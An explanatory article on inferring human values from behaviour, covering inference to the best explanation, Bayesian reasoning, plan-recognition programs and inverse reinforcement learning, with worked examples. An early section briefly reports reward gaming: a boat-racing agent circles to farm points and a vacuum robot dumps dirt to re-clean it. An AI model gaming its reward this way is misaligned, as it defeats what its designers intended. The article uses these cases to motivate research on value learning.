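# Inference to the Best Explanation as a Method for Learning Human Values

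## Inferring what people value from what they choose

Inference to the best explanation means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Detectives use it to identify culprits, and doctors use it to diagnose illnesses. Someone applying the method to human values asks which goals would best explain what a person does, then attributes those goals to that person. This matters to AI research because a machine that acts on people's behalf needs some idea of what they want, and much of the evidence it can get is their choices. Researchers call the general project "value learning."

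"Values" here is more a psychological term than an ethical one. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) takes values to be psychological facts and lets readers substitute "desire" or "preference". On this account, a value pairs an outcome with a number that represents how the person would judge the outcome if they encountered it. People can therefore value things they have never thought about. Whether getting what they value is good for them is a separate question.

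### Why learn values instead of writing them down

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error, often from a reward function written by a programmer. This function gives each state or action a number for how good it is, and the machine looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. It optimises the numbers exactly as written, even when they fail to capture what the programmer wanted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a learning agent that never finished the course in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, because it had found a bug that let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles. A common example in the field is a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and whose best plan is to dump the dirt and clean it up again.

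A careful programmer could patch both of those, but nobody knows how to do the same for everything people care about. Petersen (2020) notes in *Machines learning values*, following Nick Bostrom, that philosophers do not even agree on how to paraphrase happiness in other abstract terms, let alone in terms a computer could work with. When a task is too complex to program, Petersen's remedy is to have the machine learn it, which is how computers came to beat professionals at Go. *What is ambitious value learning?* adds that even a small error in a written specification can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space of them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still gives the difficulty of specification as the motive for learning rewards from people, since AI systems keep taking on more complex tasks.

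A machine that perfectly copied what people do, without learning their values, would perform only as well as they do and would repeat their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann say that researchers often prefer to learn a reward function when the machine has to outperform people, cope with new surroundings or be open to inspection. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes using data from human drivers to learn how much weight each feature of a drive should have in a self-driving car's reward function. The way a driver trades speed against safety should carry over to a different road, where a record of that driver's steering would be of little use.

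Learning values from data still requires people to specify some things by hand. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one reader objected that somebody must tell the machine what counts as "the human" and how to interpret that human's inconsistent behaviour, since many goals fit the same actions. The essay's author largely agreed. Asking people what they want does not easily solve the problem either. Petersen treats self-reports as one more kind of behaviour, which other evidence can outweigh.

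### Ben and the can of anchovies

De Font-Reaulx gives a simple example of the problem. Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He would do this if he wanted anchovies, but also if he wanted tuna and believed that the can contained it, perhaps because he had misread the label.

It helps to have words for the parts of this story. Ben's reward function gives a high number to getting the fish he wants and lower numbers to getting something else. His policy is the complete rule for his behaviour: what he does at this shelf, what he does when the tuna has sold out, and so on for every situation he could be in. Someone who watches him take one can learns one entry in that rule. Between the two stands what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. All of a person's rationality goes into the planner, and so do biases, forgetfulness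 and false beliefs. In symbols, a planner p takes in a reward function R and returns a policy π:

p(R) = π

Ben would put anchovies in his basket if his reward function R favoured anchovies and his planner p read labels correctly, but also if R favoured tuna and p misread them. The observer wants to know R but sees only part of Ben's policy π, and cannot observe R or p directly.

Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, which occurs when several incompatible hypotheses fit all the evidence equally well. Curve-fitting is the clearest example. As Cabrera explains in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, infinitely many equations pass through any finite set of data points.

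How serious this underdetermination is depends on whether more evidence would resolve it. In Ben's case it probably would, since someone could follow him home and see whether he frowns when he opens the can. But the arguments that trouble philosophers concern hypotheses that no evidence could ever separate. The usual example is Descartes's evil demon, who gives a person exactly the experiences that an ordinary world would produce. If more evidence could settle what people value, then learning their values is mainly a matter of collecting enough data. Otherwise, something other than observation is needed to choose between the hypotheses.

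Even if Ben reads every label correctly, we can't be sure why he chose anchovies. He may like them, or he may need them for a sauce that somebody else likes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) traces this ambiguity to people often choosing things for the rewards they expect them to lead to. As a result, common methods of learning rewards can mistake a means for an end.

### What inference to the best explanation is

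The name comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman's paper *The Inference to the Best Explanation* (1965). According to Harman, a person who reasons this way infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. Several hypotheses can usually explain the same evidence, so the reasoner has to be able to reject the others first. Harman mentions that one explanation may be better because it is simpler, more plausible or less ad hoc, or because it explains more, but he doesn't elaborate. Later writers call such features explanatory virtues.

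Harman's examples of inference to the best explanation include a detective who concludes that the butler did it, a scientist who infers that atoms exist, and a person who infers something about another person's mind from their behaviour. In the last case, Harman holds, the person is inferring that the mental fact explains the behaviour better than anything else does. Suppose somebody touches a hot stove by accident and snatches their hand away, and an onlooker concludes that the hand hurts. For the onlooker to know this, the hand must hurt and the pain must be what made it move. The same condition applies to inferring values. If Ben loves anchovies but took the can of anchovies because he thought it was tuna, a machine that concludes from this choice that he likes anchovies is right only by luck, because his liking for them had nothing to do with the choice.

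The simplest version of the method is a rule that turns up in many textbooks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), in its 2025 revision, states it more or less as follows:

Take the evidence E and the candidate explanations H₁, …, Hₙ. Infer that whichever candidate explains E best is true.

In this example, E is Ben taking the can off the shelf, and the candidate explanations are "he wants anchovies" and "he wants tuna and has misread the label". Under the rule, the machine believes the better explanation, but the rule doesn't specify what makes an explanation better or where the candidates come from. The encyclopedia calls this version manifestly defective, chiefly because the best explanation anyone has thought of may still be a poor one. Philosophers have proposed several repairs, such as requiring that the best explanation also be good enough in its own right.

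Inference to the best explanation differs from both deduction and statistical induction. In deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If Ben likes every fish in the shop, and the shop sells anchovies, then Ben likes anchovies. Statistical induction offers no such guarantee and relies only on observed frequencies: most shoppers who take anchovies like them, Ben took anchovies, so Ben probably likes them. Inference to the best explanation also lacks the guarantee, but it considers what would explain Ben's taking the can, and frequencies may be part of that. (Harman goes further and treats sound induction from observed cases as a special case of inference to the best explanation.) New information can also overturn an inference to the best explanation without contradicting any of the old evidence. If the machine learns that Ben has always hated anchovies, "he wants anchovies" is no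 longer the best explanation of why he took the can.

### Peirce's older sense of "abduction"

*Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, finds that "abduction" and "inference to the best explanation" have become essentially synonymous. But the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the word "abduction", used it to mean forming explanatory hypotheses. He left testing them to deduction and induction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* explains.

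Peirce gave the inference a three-line form, which we can apply to Ben. The surprising fact is that Ben, who hates anchovies, has taken a can of them. If he had misread the label, this would be expected. So there is reason to suspect that he misread it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt noticed that this form doesn't explain where ideas come from, because the misread label already appears in the second line, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference began. Peirce's writings on abduction also don't mention a *best* explanation, which is central to every modern version.

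The difference matters in practice because a machine whose hypotheses don't include shoppers misreading labels cannot select that explanation, however well it compares the ones it has. The philosopher Peter Lipton divided the process into two stages, first producing a limited set of plausible hypotheses and then selecting among them. *Wiring the 'Why'* builds on that division. People may reason in a less orderly way. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* argues that philosophers too readily assume people run through the rival explanations before settling on one. A walker who sees footprints on a beach can infer that someone has passed by without first ruling out the radioactive decay of foot-shaped patches of sand, and may never have heard of radioactive decay.

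### Priors, likelihoods and posteriors

Many of the methods for learning values work with probabilities, and three terms come up constantly. The prior is how probable a hypothesis is before the new evidence comes in. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is how probable the hypothesis is once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule connects them:

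P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The posterior probability of hypothesis H given evidence E, on the left, equals the likelihood times the prior, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. That overall probability is the same for every hypothesis, so only the likelihood and the prior affect how hypotheses compare.

In Ben's case, the likelihood and the prior can favour different explanations. The likelihood favours the explanation that he wants anchovies, because a man who wants anchovies will very likely take them, while a man who wants tuna will take them only in the rare case that he misreads a label. But if the machine already knows that Ben hates anchovies, the prior for "he wants anchovies" is very low, and the posterior may favour a mistake. De Font-Reaulx uses this background knowledge to show how a Bayesian method can make progress when the choice alone does not give the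 machine enough to go on.

Bayes' rule updates probabilities but cannot supply the initial ones. It also has no term for explanation, and philosophers dispute whether explanation adds anything to it.

### Four views of the problem

On the explanatory view, a learner should attribute to people the goals that best explain what they do, judging explanations by virtues such as simplicity and scope. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner assumes a model of how people choose and looks for a reward function that fits their behaviour under that model. In Bayesian theory of mind, the learner applies Bayes' rule to a model of how people perceive, plan and act, and infers a person's beliefs and desires together. Sceptics argue that behaviour alone cannot settle what anyone values, because any reward function can produce the observed behaviour when paired with some planner.

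These views overlap a good deal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined IRL as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the same task as inferring a reward function that "explains" an expert's demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir's version of IRL uses Bayes' rule to combine prior knowledge with the evidence of an expert's actions, which gives a probability for each possible reward function. Even the sceptics Armstrong and Mindermann think the inference can go ahead once the learner has "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's rewards or planners that no observation could supply. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because they agree often enough about when others are being irrational.

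The explanatory view is the hardest of the four to attribute to any one author, because its parts come from separate literatures. Harman argued that people learn about one another's minds by inference to the best explanation, but he was writing about knowledge in general, not machines. Philosophers of science contributed the explanatory virtues and most of the objections. De Font-Reaulx extends the approach from explaining actions to explaining values, arguing that a person's more basic values explain the others in the same way that values explain actions, and presents this argument as an extension of Bayesian theory of mind.

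## The explanatory view: attribute the goals that best explain the choices

De Font-Reaulx describes a woman, Miriam, who gets a flu shot. A machine watching her could record only that she prefers being vaccinated to not being vaccinated, and predict that she will accept the vaccine the next time somebody offers it. Or it could look for her reason, which is that she doesn't want the flu and believes the vaccine will help her avoid it. It could then also predict that she will keep away from a colleague with a cough, and that she will skip the shot if she finds out she is already immune. The main attraction of the explanatory view is that a person's reasons apply even in situations where nobody has seen her choose.

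A ranking of outcomes doesn't show why a person prefers some to others. In microeconomics, a utility function just assigns numbers to such a ranking, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. It can represent how much Miriam values being vaccinated and how much she values being free of flu but, as de Font-Reaulx points out, not that she values being vaccinated *because* she values being free of flu.

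Some evidence suggests that people generalise from explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists Tania Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne found that how willing participants were to extend a property from one class of things to another depended on whether the experimenters had explained the property by its parts and processes or by its purpose. But this result only describes what people do with explanations, and they could still be generalising badly.

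### What makes a goal a good explanation

Suppose Ben, the shopper from the previous section, has anchovies, capers, olives and tinned tomatoes in his basket. He might happen to like each of them, or he might be making pasta puttanesca, which uses all four.

The puttanesca explanation is simpler, because it attributes one goal to Ben instead of four. It also has more scope, since it covers the whole basket and suggests that he will probably buy garlic if he has none at home. It has to fit with background knowledge too, so it would be much less convincing if the observer knew that Ben had no kitchen. A good explanation also supplies a mechanism by which the goal led to the action. Ben wants the sauce, believes that it needs anchovies and sees a can of them. Without the belief about the recipe, wanting puttanesca would not explain why he went to that shelf.

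These virtues can conflict. "Ben wants to be happy" is simpler than any explanation that names a recipe, and it covers everything he will ever buy, but it would fit any other basket equally well. There is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against the other virtues, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that none of them is particularly well understood. The philosopher Ronald Giere claimed that they have no real content and that scientists use them only as rhetoric, a view the encyclopedia considers hard to maintain given later formal work on simplicity and coherence.

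People's sense of a good explanation can also mislead them. Lombrozo found that in some situations they greatly overestimate the probability of simple explanations compared with complicated ones. A machine that learned this bias from people would be too quick to attribute a single goal to Ben, when half of his basket is for his supper and half is for a neighbour.

Peter Lipton noticed that the "best" explanation can mean either the likeliest, which is the one most probably true, or the loveliest, which is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. His example of a likely but unlovely explanation is that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". This is hard to deny, but it doesn't help anyone understand why opium has that effect. Some conspiracy theories are lovely but unlikely, because they would make sense of many events at once but are almost certainly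 false.

An observer of Ben has the same choice. "He took the can because he wanted to take it" is nearly certain, but it doesn't help the machine predict what else he might do. "He is making puttanesca" is less certain but much more useful. Lipton thought that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, treating the understanding an explanation would give as a reason to believe it. If so, a value learner could prefer goals that make sense of a person's choices and expect them to be true more often than not. There is a long-running dispute over whether this is legitimate and whether it fits with Bayes' rule.

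### Other minds as the best explanation

Looking for Ben's reasons presupposes that Ben has a mind. The philosopher Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that even this belief is an inference to the best explanation. In his example, recounted in Stemmer's *The Hypothesis of Other Minds* (1987), a man with a deep, bleeding cut in one hand clutches it with the other, looks pale and tense, groans, and says that he is in pain. For Pargetter, the best explanation is that the man is in pain, and that his pain is much like anybody else's would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* lists the rival explanations that Pargetter rejected as implausible: that God controls other people like puppets, that the observer is the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, and that other people's mental states are nothing like the observer's own.

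An older argument for other minds reasons by analogy that because I groan when I am in pain, other people who groan are probably in pain too. Pargetter objected that this generalises from a single case to a conclusion that nobody can check. It also assumes that the differences between me and other people don't matter, which is part of what it has to show. Pargetter's argument relies only on how well the hypothesis that others have minds explains their behaviour, so it can also support belief in the minds of animals that act quite unlike humans. That would suit a machine, which may have no pains of its own to reason from. The philosopher David Chalmers doubts that anyone will find a better solution to the problem of other minds.

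The philosopher Andrew Melnyk disagreed with Pargetter, arguing that the gross behaviour people see around them is not enough to justify belief in other minds, and that they also draw on their own experience. If Melnyk is right, a machine needs some substitute for that experience, and the obvious one is a theory of human psychology that people supply.

Stemmer accepted Pargetter's method but thought that it led to a different conclusion. Damage to certain nerve pathways makes an injured person groan less, so explaining all the evidence requires attributing neurological states to the person as well as pain. But the neurological states can then explain the evidence on their own, and it is simpler to leave the pain out. One reply is that pain may itself be a state of the nervous system, in which case leaving out the word "pain" makes the hypothesis no simpler. The objection also matters little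 for value learning, because a machine meant to help Miriam has to know that she is trying to avoid flu, whatever state leads her to get vaccinated. Stemmer does show that "choose the simpler hypothesis" settles very little until people agree on what to count.

### Running the method on a computer

In the 1980s, computer scientists began writing programs that reason like this. They called the task "plan recognition", which means inferring a person's goals from their actions. According to *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013), in 1985 work with Drew McDermott, Eugene Charniak was apparently the first to argue that plan recognition is a form of abduction.

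A program of this kind needs rules that each give a possible cause of something. One rule might be that people who want a food and believe a shop sells it go to that shop. Given an observed action, the program works backwards through the rules until it reaches assumptions for which it has no further cause. A set of assumptions explains the actions if they follow from it logically. Many sets usually explain the same actions, so each assumption has a numerical penalty, and the program searches for the set with the lowest total penalty.

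In *Interpretation As Abduction*, Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues (1993) interpreted texts using this method, which they called weighted abduction. Their program looked for the smallest set of assumptions that would explain why a text was true. In *Weighted Abduction For Plan Ascription*, Appelt and Pollack (1992) applied the method to behaviour and argued that it was well suited to reasoning about people's mental states.

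The costs can be interpreted in terms of probability. In *Probabilistic Semantics for Cost Based Abduction*, Charniak and Shimony (1990) proved that finding the lowest-cost explanation is equivalent to finding the most probable one in a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. If the cost of each assumption is the negative logarithm of its probability, then adding costs is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the set of assumptions with the lowest total cost is the most probable.

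*Commonsense Interpretation of Triangle Behavior* (Gordon, 2016) describes a program whose arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. Its problems come from a 1944 animated film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. Two triangles and a circle move around a box with a door, and people who watch the film describe the shapes as characters with goals and feelings. In one problem, a circle runs up to a small triangle and pushes it, and then a big triangle chases the circle. The program has to explain why the big triangle does this.

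The program's most probable explanation is that the circle meant to attack the small triangle, and that the big triangle, which likes the small one, is angry. It combines these probabilities:

| Assumption or rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| The circle has a goal | 0.5 |
| There is an attack by the circle on the small triangle | 0.1 |
| An attacker approaches its victim | 0.3 |
| An attacker pushes its victim | 0.1 |
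| The big triangle likes the small triangle | 0.2 |
| A character gets angry at whoever attacks somebody it likes | 0.9 |
| An angry character gives chase | 0.2 |

These probabilities multiply to 0.000054. The number is tiny because it is the probability of the whole story, and it matters only in comparison with the alternatives. One alternative explains the push in the same way but treats the chase as something that just happened, which has a probability of 0.01 under Gordon's rules. The anger explanation accounts for the chase with the last three rows of the table, which multiply to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036. The whole story is therefore 3.6 times as probable with anger as with an unexplained chase. In negative base-10 logarithms, where lower means more probable, the anger explanation adds about 1.44 and the unexplained chase adds 2.

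But anger is a better explanation of the chase than none only because the program was also given the push. It had already assumed an attack to explain why the circle ran up and pushed the small triangle, so it could use the attack again to explain the anger without counting the attack's probability twice. If it had been given only the chase, the same explanation would have had to include the attack, with its probability of 0.1, and 0.036 would have dropped to 0.0036. That is less than 0.01, so the program would have done better to leave the chase unexplained. An assumption lowers an explanation's probability only once, however many observations it helps to explain, so the calculation favors scope, meaning goals that explain many choices.

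Gordon's program picked the answer that human raters had agreed on in 91 of 100 such problems, where guessing would get about 50. This score overstates how well the method works, as Gordon more or less acknowledges. He wrote the 136 rules by hand with these problems in mind, and he chose the probabilities by intuition. Each problem also came with two possible answers, and the program only had to rank the right one higher. In 56 problems, the right answer was part of the program's single most probable explanation. That number is more relevant to learning someone's values, because a machine doing so wouldn't be given two answers to choose from.

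The program also failed on some problems. In one, a triangle goes to a door and hesitates to open it because it feels conflicted. The list of events given to the program ended when the triangle reached the door, so it contained no hesitation to explain. A value learner would often have this trouble, because people also show what they care about by what they hold back from doing. Another problem involved eleven observations, and the program couldn't search all the combinations of assumptions in a reasonable time.

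Building explanations gradually can keep the search manageable. *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) separates the task into constructing plans that could explain the actions and then selecting the most probable. *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (Goldman and Charniak, 2013), a paper from around 1990 that went online much later, describes a story-reading program called Wimp3 that does both one word at a time. When Wimp3 reads "Jack went to the liquor-store", the word "liquor-store" prompts it to add a plan to buy liquor as a possible explanation. "Went" can also mean "died", but the grammar of the sentence excludes that meaning, so the program doesn't generate explanations for Jack's death.

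How much an observation supports a goal also depends on how it reached the observer. *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (Charniak and Goldman, 2013) gives the example of a story in which Jack takes Mary to a restaurant and the menu is in French. Readers suspect that the menu will be a problem because authors mention things for a reason, even though most people who go to fancy restaurants in real life manage fine. If an author is *k* times more likely to mention an object when it has a role in somebody's plan, then by Bayes' rule a mention makes it *k* times more probable that the object has such a role. The same reasoning applies to a machine that learns from people. If Ben picks out a few choices to show the machine what he likes, each is better evidence than a choice the machine happened to see.

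All these programs need someone to write down what causes what, which is feasible for two triangles and a circle but not for human life in general. Language models can now propose explanations without hand-written rules, though that doesn't establish how well those explanations predict what people do. An earlier solution was to assume that people act sensibly and use a planning program to work out what sensible action would look like. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) describes how, for each possible goal, the planner compares the easiest plan that includes the actions observed so far with the easiest plan that doesn't. If Ben has walked straight past the tuna, any plan for buying tuna now includes a pointless detour, so he probably didn't come for tuna. "Cost" here means the effort Ben's plan takes, whereas earlier it applied to the observer's assumptions.

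### Inferring one value from another

The approaches described so far infer people's goals from their actions. De Font-Reaulx thinks this leaves out most of what people value, because they never get a chance to act on it. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, for instance, but has never had to run away from one. A machine could correctly learn every value that a person can communicate through behaviour and still be wrong about the rest. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem.

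The problem gets worse as machines become more capable. A program that chooses Ben's next song needs little information beyond his taste in music. A machine that could cause unprecedented events would also need information about what he would think of them.

Statistics can help predict what people value. Spotify compares listeners with one another to predict whether they will like bands they have never heard. But many human situations are too personal to predict well from data about other people, and nobody has data on new technologies or catastrophes that have never happened. De Font-Reaulx admits that human values look messy. People care about fast cars, freedom of speech, Liverpool scoring and the survival of the tiger, and no simple principle such as pleasure seems to cover them all.

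People routinely predict the values of strangers. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values health and an intact body, and a scorpion threatens both. He argues that people value many things as means to other things they value more, so their more basic values explain the rest. For example, Miriam values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. An observer could predict the vaccination from her attitude to flu, or infer that attitude from seeing her get vaccinated.

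His appendix turns this into a formula. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o), meaning what it is worth for its own sake, plus the difference it makes to the other outcomes x₁, …, xₙ that it affects:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

The impact of o on an outcome x is the expected value with respect to x if o happens, minus the same thing if o doesn't happen:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

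Here ¬ means "not", and P(x | o) is how probable the person thinks x would be given o. The sum should include only the direct effects of o, because V(x) already includes the value of whatever x leads to.

Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She believes that her risk of flu is 2% with the vaccine and 10% without it. She gets nothing out of being vaccinated for its own sake, so r(Vaccinated) = 0, and

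V(Vaccinated) = (−100 × 0.02) − (−100 × 0.10) = −2 + 10 = +8

If she also hates needles enough to put r(Vaccinated) at −3, the total falls to +5 and she still gets the shot. If she then learns that she is already immune, the vaccine makes no difference to her risk, so the impact is zero, the total is −3, and she declines the shot.

The formula also applies to choices Miriam has never faced. Suppose she believes a new nasal spray would halve her risk of flu. Before her vaccination, the spray would cut the risk from 10% to 5% and be worth +5 to her, but afterwards it would cut the risk from 2% to 1% and be worth only +1. A machine that stored only "+5" for the spray would be badly wrong after her vaccination, whereas one that represented her reason for wanting it would get both values right.

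The probabilities in the formula can overstate the vaccine's effect. If people who get vaccinated also tend to wash their hands more, part of their lower flu risk comes from the hand-washing. De Font-Reaulx therefore asks how probable flu would be if Miriam's vaccination status changed but the causes of that status stayed the same. Causal modellers write this with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do operator".

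De Font-Reaulx thinks that research on inverse reinforcement learning has overlooked this. He argues that a learner that sees Miriam get her shot might naturally conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, which leaves it no way to connect the vaccine to the flu. This failure comes from how researchers set up the problem, since a learner whose model included the flu and its causes could assign the reward to staying healthy and derive the vaccine's value from that. De Font-Reaulx says that reinforcement learning already has the basic tools for this, and he hopes to see them built into inverse reinforcement learning.

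### What the learner has to know already

To infer some of a person's values from others, the machine must take into account what the person believes. Suppose it has learned that vaccination is worth 8 to Miriam, and it has to estimate how much she dislikes the flu. She believes the vaccine lowers her risk by eight percentage points, so the machine should divide 8 by 0.08 and get 100. If it mistakenly used four points, it would get 200 and overestimate her dislike of the flu by a factor of two. And if she got the shot because her employer insisted, her choice is evidence about how much she values her job, and perhaps not about the flu at all. Errors like these would carry over into the machine's later inferences.

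The formula also can't rule out a useless answer by itself. The machine could set r(Vaccinated) to 8, assume that vaccination affects nothing else, and fit the observation perfectly. The explanatory virtues give it a reason to prefer the explanation in terms of flu. Once Miriam has also washed her hands and avoided her coughing colleague, a single dislike of flu explains three choices that would otherwise need three separate intrinsic values.

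How well this approach works depends on how much of what people value is a means to something else. De Font-Reaulx claims overwhelming support from cognitive neuroscience, where many studies explain motivation by expected-value calculations in a common currency of subjective value. These studies bear on how people weigh their options, but their results would be much the same whether a person had three basic values or three thousand. That number matters a great deal to a value learner because the formula takes every intrinsic value as given. The scorpion example is also weak evidence, since a machine could learn that people dislike scorpions directly from the plentiful records of that dislike. Unprecedented catastrophes make a better case, because most of what people care about depends on their staying alive.

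Other values are hard to infer this way because little or nothing more basic explains them. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's remark that a man who exercises will say he wants to stay healthy, and that he wants this because sickness is painful, but that he can give no reason why he hates pain. Given that someone loves Liverpool, a machine can infer that they would be upset if the club went bankrupt. But it probably could not have inferred the love of Liverpool from anything more basic, since plenty of people with the same basic needs support Everton.

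## The inverse reinforcement learning view: fit a reward function under a fixed model of choice

Even if nothing more basic explains why someone loves Liverpool, a machine can still estimate how much they love it from what they do, such as how far they travel to matches and what they give up to pay for them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes this kind of estimate from people's choices. The learner relies on an assumption about how a person's rewards lead to their choices, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls a behavioural model. In the notation p(R) = π, researchers specify the planner p, and the learner solves for R.

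The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states a person can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The learner knows or estimates all of these and lacks only the rewards. The methods below use Q(s, a), the total discounted reward a person can expect if they take action a in state s and choose as well as possible from then on.

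*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists have long estimated preferences too, because rewards carry over to situations nobody has observed. For example, Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that economists can't tell from past sales what a much lower tax would do. They therefore used a model of how people own and trade cars to estimate what Danes want from their cars, and then predicted what Danes would do under other tax rates.

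### Assuming that people choose perfectly

The earliest IRL algorithms assume that the person always takes the best action. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by working out which reward functions are consistent with that. Call the person's usual action in every state a₁. Their condition, as The Gradient sets it out, is that for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

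Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_a is a table of the probabilities that action a leads from one state to another. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state to a person who always takes the usual action, a₁. The condition therefore requires that the usual action lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to.

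Many reward functions pass this test, so Ng and Russell added a way to choose among them. Their algorithm looks for the rewards that maximise

Σₛ [Q(s, a₁) − max Q(s, a)] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

where the maximum is over the actions other than a₁, and no reward may exceed a fixed size. The first part favours rewards that make the person's choices much better than the next best ones. The second part penalises large rewards, and a larger λ leaves fewer states with any reward at all.

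Suppose a walker comes to a fork and takes the path to a lake rather than the path to a wood. Ignoring discounting, the condition requires only that the lake be worth at least as much as the wood. If the programmer caps the size of rewards at 1 and sets λ below 1, the algorithm gives the lake +1 and the wood −1. If λ is above 1, it gives both of them 0. The programmer's settings therefore determine how far the lake comes out ahead of the wood, which the walker's choice leaves open.

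A full policy is rarely available, so another of Ng and Russell's algorithms works from recorded journeys. It describes each state by a few features, such as a car's average speed, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. It then repeatedly looks for weights under which the person's journeys receive more reward than those of every policy it has generated so far.

### Allowing for mistakes

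A walker who goes left nine times out of ten is awkward for this approach, because both turns can be optimal only if the lake and the wood are worth exactly the same. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), dealt with such cases by assuming what researchers now call Boltzmann rationality. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but the person can take any of them:

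P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ(s, b))

The sum is over all actions b available in state s. The parameter α represents how reliably the person chooses well. At α = 0 they choose at random, and when α is large they take the best action almost every time.

Ramachandran and Amir state their other assumptions openly. The person is trying to get as much total reward as possible, and is not, for example, trying things out to see what happens. Their policy also stays the same over time. This lets the learner treat each choice as a separate piece of evidence and multiply the probabilities:

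P(R | choices) ∝ P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(a_k | s_k, R) × P(R)

In this formula, a₁ to a_k are the k actions the learner observed, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If the learner needs a single estimate, the mean of this posterior distribution has the lowest expected squared error.

Back at the fork, suppose there are just two candidates. Under the first reward function left is better by 1, and under the second right is better by 1. The learner starts with even odds and sets α to 1. The first reward function gives a left turn a probability of

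e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 3.718 = 73%

and the second gives it 27%. Because the priors are equal, a single left turn makes the first reward function 73% probable. Every further left turn multiplies the odds by 2.718, so after three of them the odds are about 20 to 1, or 95%.

Now suppose the walker turns left out of habit. They used to work by the lake and still turn that way without thinking, although they would now enjoy the wood more, by exactly 1. The learner sees the same three left turns and does the same arithmetic, so it becomes 95% confident in the wrong reward function. After ten left turns it is more than 99.99% confident. Collecting more data makes the error worse because the learner treats each turn as evidence of what the walker now likes, when the turns carry no information about that.

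The learner can't come up with habit by itself, but a researcher who thought of it could add it to the model. If the learner gives a 20% prior probability to the walker always going left whatever the rewards, the first reward function is 70% probable after three left turns and 54% probable after ten. Someone choosing by reward would probably have gone right at least once in ten walks, so an unbroken run suggests habit. Skalse and Abate work out mathematically, for the common models, how far people can depart from the assumed model before the inference fails.

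Moderate departures from the assumed model of choice can be harmless. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, using simulated agents that did not follow the Boltzmann formula. One kind had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other did not plan quite far enough ahead. Their method still came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's did.

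They also showed that if the person's choices are optimal and the learner knows all of them, Ng and Russell's method gives the single most probable reward function under a prior that makes rewards near zero more likely. The penalty on large rewards, which looks like a preference for simple answers, therefore amounts to a belief that most states matter little to people.

The Boltzmann formula fits two explanations of why a walker who prefers left sometimes turns right. If the walker likes left better by 1, the formula predicts a right turn 27% of the time. Ramachandran and Amir treat those turns as mistakes. Rawat and Rust show that economists get the same percentages by assuming that the walker never makes a mistake and that each option has an additional random attraction, which the walker feels but the observer can't see. On that reading, the walker went right because they had a reason to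 that day. A machine meant to correct people's mistakes would steer the walker left under the first explanation and ought to leave them alone under the second, but it can't tell from turns at a single fork which explanation is correct.

### Maximum entropy

Applying the Boltzmann formula one decision at a time can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose a driver likes three routes from A to B equally. One is a separate road, while the other two share a road at first and split later. The driver has two equally good options at the first junction, so the formula gives the separate road 50% and each of the other routes 25%. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the formula to whole routes instead, which gives each a third.

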